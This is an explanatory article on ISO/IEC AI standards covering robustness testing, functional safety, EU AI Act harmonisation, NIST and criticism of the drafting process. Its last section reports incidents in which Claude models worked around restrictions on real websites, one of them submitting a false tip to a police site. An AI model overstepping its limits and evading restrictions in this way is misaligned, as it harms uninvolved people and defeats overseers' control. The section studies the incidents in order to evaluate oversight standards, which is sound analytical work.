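| Separability metrics | Estimated minimum change needed to alter a decision | Only to compare models |
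| Statistical reliability engineering | Estimated probability that the system violates a robustness property | Pass if below the threshold |
| Curvature analysis | How curved the surface formed by the network's outputs is | Only to compare models |

In a targeted test of a program that judges whether a review is positive, a tester can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typos and see whether the verdict changes. The tester can also add a compliment to the end of the review and check that the program doesn't become noticeably less confident that the review is positive. The typo test only compares two outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct verdict, but a program that gives the same wrong verdict both times will pass.

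With ordinary random sampling, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. Multi-level splitting, a method used in reliability engineering to study rare failures, needs fewer tests because it moves in stages towards inputs that are closer to failure. If one in ten samples passes each of six stages, the estimated probability of failure is one in a million.

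The same part of the draft suggests measuring a network's uncertainty and treats consistently high confidence as a sign of robustness. This is weaker evidence because networks can be confidently wrong, especially on inputs an attacker has designed to fool them.

Each method needs suitable data, which the draft divides into three types. A common dataset represents one domain, and testers alter its items automatically. Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs that differ only in the feature under test, such as the same sentence with and without noise. Set-level contrastive data consist of two separate collections, one normal and one abnormal, and are often easier to obtain but harder to interpret. For example, if daytime images come from Berlin and night-time images from Madrid, a drop in accuracy could be due to the darkness or to the city.

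Unlike TR 24029-1, the draft contains requirements. Users must document the domain, test perturbations separately where possible, and test meaningful combinations of them. After release, they must regularly collect new data and check them against the same thresholds. If the network keeps learning, they must test it on both the old and new data.

Users must set their own thresholds before the assessment and justify their choice. A developer who sets none at the start of a project can set them during development, after measuring baseline performance. This is practical because it can be hard to know in advance what is achievable, but it also lets the developer choose a threshold that the system is likely to meet. Voting on the draft had closed by June 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project page.

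### Testing the performance-drop rule

Under the draft, a system counts as robust if "the measured performance drop is lower than" a threshold. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, a system that gets 94% right on 1,000 normal items and 90% on 1,000 separate abnormal items would pass, because its measured drop is 4 points.

With samples of this size, though, some of the drop could be due to chance. The standard error is:

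√(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points

The 95% confidence interval for the true drop is therefore about 1.6 to 6.4 points, so the system could be well within the limit or could exceed it. A system whose true accuracy falls from 94% to 88% would pass this test about one time in five.

With the same two accuracies, each set would need about 5,600 items for the whole interval to fall below 5 points. Paired data would also narrow the interval. If testers altered the same 1,000 items, and 50 correct answers became wrong while 10 wrong answers became correct, the interval would shrink to about 2.5 to 5.5 points, which still extends above 5.

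The method for deciding on robustness in TR 24029-1 already includes an appropriate statistical test, but the draft of Part 3 leaves it out of its pass rule. The simplest correction would be to require the upper end of the drop's confidence interval, not just the measured drop, to be below the threshold. Until the rule changes, a customer who receives a pass result should ask how many items the developer tested.

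### How far the methods reach for large language models

Large language models are neural networks, so the 24029 series covers them in principle, but formal proofs are the hardest part to apply. Most of these models are transformers, which use self-attention to let each part of a text influence how the model processes the others. ISO/IEC identify self-attention as the most difficult part of a transformer to verify. The bounds for the small network above became too wide because the method lost track of one input that appeared in two places. The same problem arises in transformers because every word affects many calculations at once.

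The number of possible inputs is also a problem. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four acceptable synonyms, there are 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. A formal method can avoid running each version separately, but it needs bounds that hold for all of them and are tight enough to be useful. Even then, the proof would cover only that sentence and those synonyms.

It can also be unclear what to prove. A stability requirement depends on knowing what the output should be. For a spam filter, each email has a correct label, but a chatbot can answer the same question well in many different words. A tester could define stability more narrowly, for example as refusing a dangerous request however the user phrases it. But someone would then have to define what counts as a refusal, and to use a formal method they would have to define it mathematically.

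Statistical methods are more practical, since targeted tests and measurements of performance drops only require running the model. However, under the draft of Part 3, developers should keep test data independent of training data as far as is reasonably practical, and this is hard to check for a model trained on much of the public internet. Random sampling can also miss the unusual prompts that a determined attacker would look for. The ISO/IEC testing series, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, has separate parts on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and on prompts for generative AI. For a chatbot, these parts are probably more relevant than the formal methods in 24029-2.

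### Functional safety

When a failure could injure someone, engineers have to show more than robustness. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a press when a hand comes too close. TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety. It defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, according to its official preview (ISO/IEC, 2024), which is a narrower definition than the one in ISO/IEC 23894.

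TR 5469 covers three situations. AI can be part of the safety function, for example when a neural network recognises a hand. A non-AI safety function can guard a machine that AI controls, for example when a conventional limiter caps a robot's speed. Engineers can also use AI to design a safety function that may contain no AI itself.

The report then classifies each use of AI along two axes. The first is the usage level, shown here with illustrative examples for a press:

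| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | A network stops the press |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but without automated decisions | A network diagnoses wear in the brake |
| B1 | Used only in development; the resulting function can make automated decisions | AI helps write the software that stops the press |
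| B2 | Used only in development; the resulting function makes no automated decisions | AI helps write the software for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | AI plans the work, which changes how often the press has to stop |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | AI forecasts orders on an isolated computer |

The second axis is the class of technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. This is plausible for a simple model based on well-understood physics but much harder for a deep network, because nobody fully specifies its behaviour in advance and its training data may lack rare but critical cases. Some functional safety standards forbid AI. Where engineers cannot show compliance directly, TR 5469 offers a three-stage procedure in which they choose the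 properties the system needs at each stage and derive acceptance criteria from them.

Combining the two axes gives a qualitative picture of relative risk. An opaque network at level D may need little more than proof that it is isolated, whereas the same network at level A1 needs strong evidence that it works.

TR 5469 also describes protective designs. A supervisor can keep the AI's actions within fixed limits, or a detector can switch to a simpler system when something looks wrong. For many machines this is probably the most convincing option, because engineers can verify these safeguards by conventional means without understanding the AI. It works only if they can specify the safe limits, which is easy for a maximum speed but not for a requirement such as "do not misread the road ahead".

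Redundancy is another option, but it helps less when the networks make the same errors. Two networks that each miss 1% of hands will both miss the same hand only once in 10,000 cases if their errors are independent. If they were trained on the same data and fail on the same cases, the figure could be as high as one in 100.

TR 5469 sets no requirements, but its successor, the TS 22440 series, will. SC 42 approved TR 5469 as a WG 3 project in April 2020 and later invited comments from IEC SC 65A, which is responsible for IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. According to ISO/IEC, SC 42 agreed in April 2023 to form a joint group with SC 65A and to ballot a project on requirements. Part 1 of TS 22440 will contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

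DIN's project description covers the same three situations as TR 5469, but extends the third to include using AI to verify safety functions. It also specifies that Part 1 is for use with the applicable functional safety standards. A manufacturer whose sector standard forbids AI will therefore still need that standard to change, even if its system meets every requirement in TS 22440.

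## Use in regulation, and criticism of the documents

Companies can ignore WG 3's documents unless a law, a contract or a customer refers to them. The EU's AI Act gives standards a defined legal role. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that score loan applications or rank job candidates. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act states these requirements in general terms and leaves most of the technical detail to European standards.

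### How a standard gains legal effect

There are four steps:

1. Request. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that support particular articles of the Act. It made its first request in 2023 and revised it in 2025.
2. Drafting. JTC 21 writes the text and adds an annex that matches its clauses to the Act. Independent consultants check the match. National standards bodies comment on the draft and normally vote on the final version.
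3. Citation. The Commission reviews the published standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
4. Presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the Act, which the European Commission summarises in its request, authorities presume that a system that meets the cited standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

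Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, stress that the legal effect comes from the citation, not from the standard. A provider can still comply in its own way, but must then defend its method without the presumption.

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard to complete all four steps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. A lender that follows EN 18286 has evidence that its processes are in order, but it must show separately that its scoring system is accurate.

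### Adoption without citation

Europe has adopted several WG 3 documents, but companies that follow them gain no presumption of conformity. CEN approved EN ISO/IEC 23894 in February 2024, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. According to the foreword in CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the standards bodies of 34 countries had to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Seven of those countries, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland, are outside the EU. The obligation applies only to the standards bodies, and companies are free to ignore the standard.

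The same is true of the other WG 3 documents that Europe has adopted, including ISO/IEC 25059 on quality, ISO/IEC 12792 on transparency, TS 12791 and TR 24027 on bias, and TR 24029-1 on robustness. A buyer can check a standard's status in a catalogue. The Serbian standards body, ISS, explains that if the word "harmonized" does not appear beside the name of the EU law, the Official Journal has not cited the standard under that law.

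### Why JTC 21 writes its own texts

The main reason is that "risk" has different meanings in the Act and in ISO/IEC 23894. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and focuses on harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 23894 treats risk in relation to an organisation's objectives. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, pointed to this difference in its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The Centre also wanted standards for AI systems as products, whereas much of the international work is about how organisations run themselves.

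JTC 21's draft on risk management, prEN 18228, follows the Act. According to its scope clause in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The provider of a loan-scoring system must therefore assess harm to wrongly rejected applicants, even if the lender loses no money.

ISO has two traditions of its own, one about running organisations and the other about safe products, so the disagreement is not simply between Europe and ISO. JTC 21 took its definition of risk management from an ISO/IEC guide in the product-safety tradition, and its idea of a "risk management file" from ISO's standard for medical devices. WG 3 itself used probability and severity of harm in TR 5469, on functional safety.

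There is also a good case for keeping to international standards. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that European standards import or refer to clauses from international standards where possible. This would reduce conflicts for companies that sell in several regions and bring supporting tools to market sooner. World Trade Organization rules also favour international standards, except where they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a law's purpose.

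A separate European text seems justified for risk management, because the definition of risk determines whose losses count. It is harder to justify for measuring robustness, because the drop in a system's accuracy in fog, for example, is the same whether the concern is pedestrian safety or company profits.

### Where the European texts stand

| Subject | JTC 21's text | Status in 2026 | Related WG 3 documents |
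|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft for public enquiry, May | ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | German draft edition dated January 2027 | ISO/IEC 12792 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry closed on 7 October | ISO/IEC 42105, TS 8200 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | In development | ISO/IEC 25059, TS 25058 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project since August | ISO/IEC 24029 series |
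| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development in July | TR 24027, TS 12791 |

*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists most of these projects. The dates for human oversight come from DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and those for robustness come from DIN's project page for Part 5. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the part on accuracy.

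The numbering can mislead readers. Part 2 used to cover accuracy and robustness but now covers transparency, although DIN's project page still has the old title. The Spanish AI agency, AESIA, also refers to Part 2 in its non-binding guide to robustness.

The EU has given the committee more time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2028. It also amends the EU regulation on machinery.

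This may still not be enough. The Commission cited EN 18286 almost a year after the standard's public enquiry began. At that pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by about the end of 2026 to be cited before December 2027. CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, entered its enquiry in May 2026, but its catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. The robustness standard became a separate project only in August and is probably at greater risk of missing the deadline.

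### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, shortly before ISO/IEC 23894 came out. The two documents share some definitions. NIST adapted its account of risk from ISO 31000 and accepts that consequences can be good or bad. It took its definitions of reliability and robustness from the trustworthiness vocabulary of JTC 1/WG 13.

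NIST also published a crosswalk, a table that matches parts of its framework to the final draft of 23894. An organisation can use it to find records that serve both documents. The table does not show that an organisation following one document has also followed the other.

ISO/IEC 23894 adds advice to the clauses of ISO 31000, while NIST's framework, which is free, is organised into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map describes the system's context and identifies risks, Measure tests and tracks the risks, and Manage decides how to respond. Together they contain 72 short statements of outcomes. NIST also distinguishes harm to people from harm to organisations, so the rejected applicant's loss is separate from any loss to the organisation.

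NIST's AI Risk Management Framework remains voluntary. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Some state laws give the framework more weight. In Texas, a company that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law through an internal review can have a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework. ISO/IEC 23894 might qualify, but the law does not name it.

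### Adoption in other countries

A national standards body adopts an ISO text by making it a national standard, usually with a new prefix. Selling the ISO text in a webshop does not count as adoption. Governments can refer to a standard whether or not their national body has adopted it.

The United Kingdom's national standards body had to adopt ISO/IEC 23894 because it is a member of CEN. In its 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the UK government suggested several WG 3 documents to regulators, including TR 24027 for fairness and 23894 for accountability, but did not make any of them compulsory. Australia has adopted ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 as Australian standards. Its government drew on both in the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024, which it replaced with shorter guidance in 2025.

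Japan and China have both adopted ISO/IEC 42001, as JIS Q 42001 and GB/T 45081. The GB/T prefix means that the Chinese standard is recommended rather than mandatory. These adoptions do little for WG 3, because 42001 is WG 1's standard. National bodies probably find it more attractive than guidance on risk because organizations can be certified against it.

### Missing thresholds and paid texts

The Joint Research Centre argued in its 2024 brief that the EU AI Act needs standards with clear, verifiable requirements. Much of WG 3's output is guidance, and even its documents that set requirements, such as TS 12791, let organisations choose their own limits.

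Bisconti and Galisai reply that a general standard cannot set useful limits for every sector, because a miss rate tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the methods and sector standards to set the numbers. JTC 21 has the same difficulty. Its draft prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable level.

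This is a good answer on thresholds but not on methods. For instance, a general standard could require a confidence interval for every measured drop in performance without deciding how large a drop is acceptable. The sector standards would also have to exist before a lender or hospital could use them.

Price is another obstacle. DIN sells even the draft on human oversight from €105.20. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, took the Commission to court over access to toy safety standards. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled in their favour, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in their disclosure.

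The same reasoning should apply to EN 18286 now that the Commission has cited it. But that reasoning does not help someone who wants to read ISO/IEC 23894, which has no such legal effect. ISO and IEC argue that sales fund their work, and in late 2024 they brought a case against the Commission over the release of standards that contain their text.

### Industry influence and delay

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 for its January 2025 report *Bias Baked In* and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman later took up a complaint from a group that had questioned the Commission about transparency and the mix of experts in JTC 21. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness about the work.

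One reply is that national bodies vote, not companies. Consumer groups also take part. The European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

But a vote at the end gives people less influence than months of drafting. A company can pay an employee to attend dozens of WG 3 teleconferences a year far more easily than a small charity can. The 55% figure is for JTC 21, so it does not show who dominates WG 3, but the cost of taking part is a problem in both.

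Reducing delay can make this worse. According to the law firm CMS, slow progress on the European standards led to calls to postpone parts of the Act. CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 with a faster procedure for the most delayed drafts. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the formal vote if its public enquiry is successful, and that JTC 21 will deal with the comments in the next version. A small group would finish the drafting.

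CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and point out that the enquiry stays open to everyone. According to CMS, several committee members warned that it could undermine consensus. Their concern is reasonable, because a serious error found during the enquiry may still end up in the first edition.

WG 3 has not taken this shortcut, and its work is slow too. Its guidance on human oversight was still unpublished almost three years after national bodies approved the project. NIST published its profile for generative AI in July 2024, and two years later SC 42's guidance on the subject was still in development.

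### General-purpose models and agents

The most serious criticism is about AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with tools such as web browsers and databases. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, that the European standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

Neither the Act nor the draft standards use "agent" as a category. Nannini and colleagues defend this as a deliberate choice that avoids rewriting definitions whenever the technology changes, and note that the risk management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. But they accept that recent research on attacks against agents came too late for the cybersecurity draft, and that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's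 requirements.

These arguments are about the European texts. A recent case gives a way to test WG 3's documents as well.

### A test case: Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

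The comparison below is analysis based on the official previews of WG 3's documents and ISO/IEC's description of 42105. It is not a finding by Anthropic or ISO/IEC.

ISO/IEC 23894 covers organisations that develop AI as well as those that use it. To follow it, Anthropic would have had to identify the risks of giving a model live internet access, consider people outside the company, and monitor whether its precautions worked. Cutting off that access is a risk treatment that Anthropic could have chosen before the incidents. However, the standard would have let Anthropic decide how much risk to accept. The police and Anthropic differed on how serious the events were, and ISO/IEC 23894 has no rule for whose view should count.

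TS 8200, on controllability, applies more directly to what went wrong. A controllable system must carry out its controller's instructions, and a model that gets around a restriction does not. The undetected police tip suggests that the system also failed to show its state, because nobody who could intervene knew what had happened. Under TS 8200, Anthropic would have looked for unsafe states in advance and tested whether staff could take control. That search can never be complete for a deep learning system, so it might have missed this exact problem. The forthcoming 42105 would add advice on human monitoring throughout the life cycle, including during evaluations.

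The robustness standards help less because they mostly deal with changes to a network's inputs, while the problem here was a series of actions. Reachability analysis, in ISO/IEC 24029-2, is the most relevant method because it covers repeated actions, but it needs a model of the system's environment, and nobody has an adequate model of the whole web.

Judging by the previews, none of these documents has specific rules on which websites an agent may use, what it may submit there, or how soon a developer must tell the owner of an affected site. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing an agent's permissions outside the model itself. In this case, a separate program could have blocked all form submissions, which would probably have been more reliable than an instruction to the model.

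JTC 21's standards would not have filled the gap, because they support the rules for high-risk systems, and general-purpose models have a separate Code of Practice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission did question Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents in November.

SC 42 has begun work on parts of the problem. Portail Qualité's list for July 2026 includes TS 25568 (risks in generative AI), ISO/IEC 24970 (logging) and ISO/IEC 25870 (what data to include in AI incident reports). Better logs could help a developer notice a false police tip sooner, and a common report format could make it easier to tell the police that the tip was false. None of the SC 42 titles on the list mentions agents.
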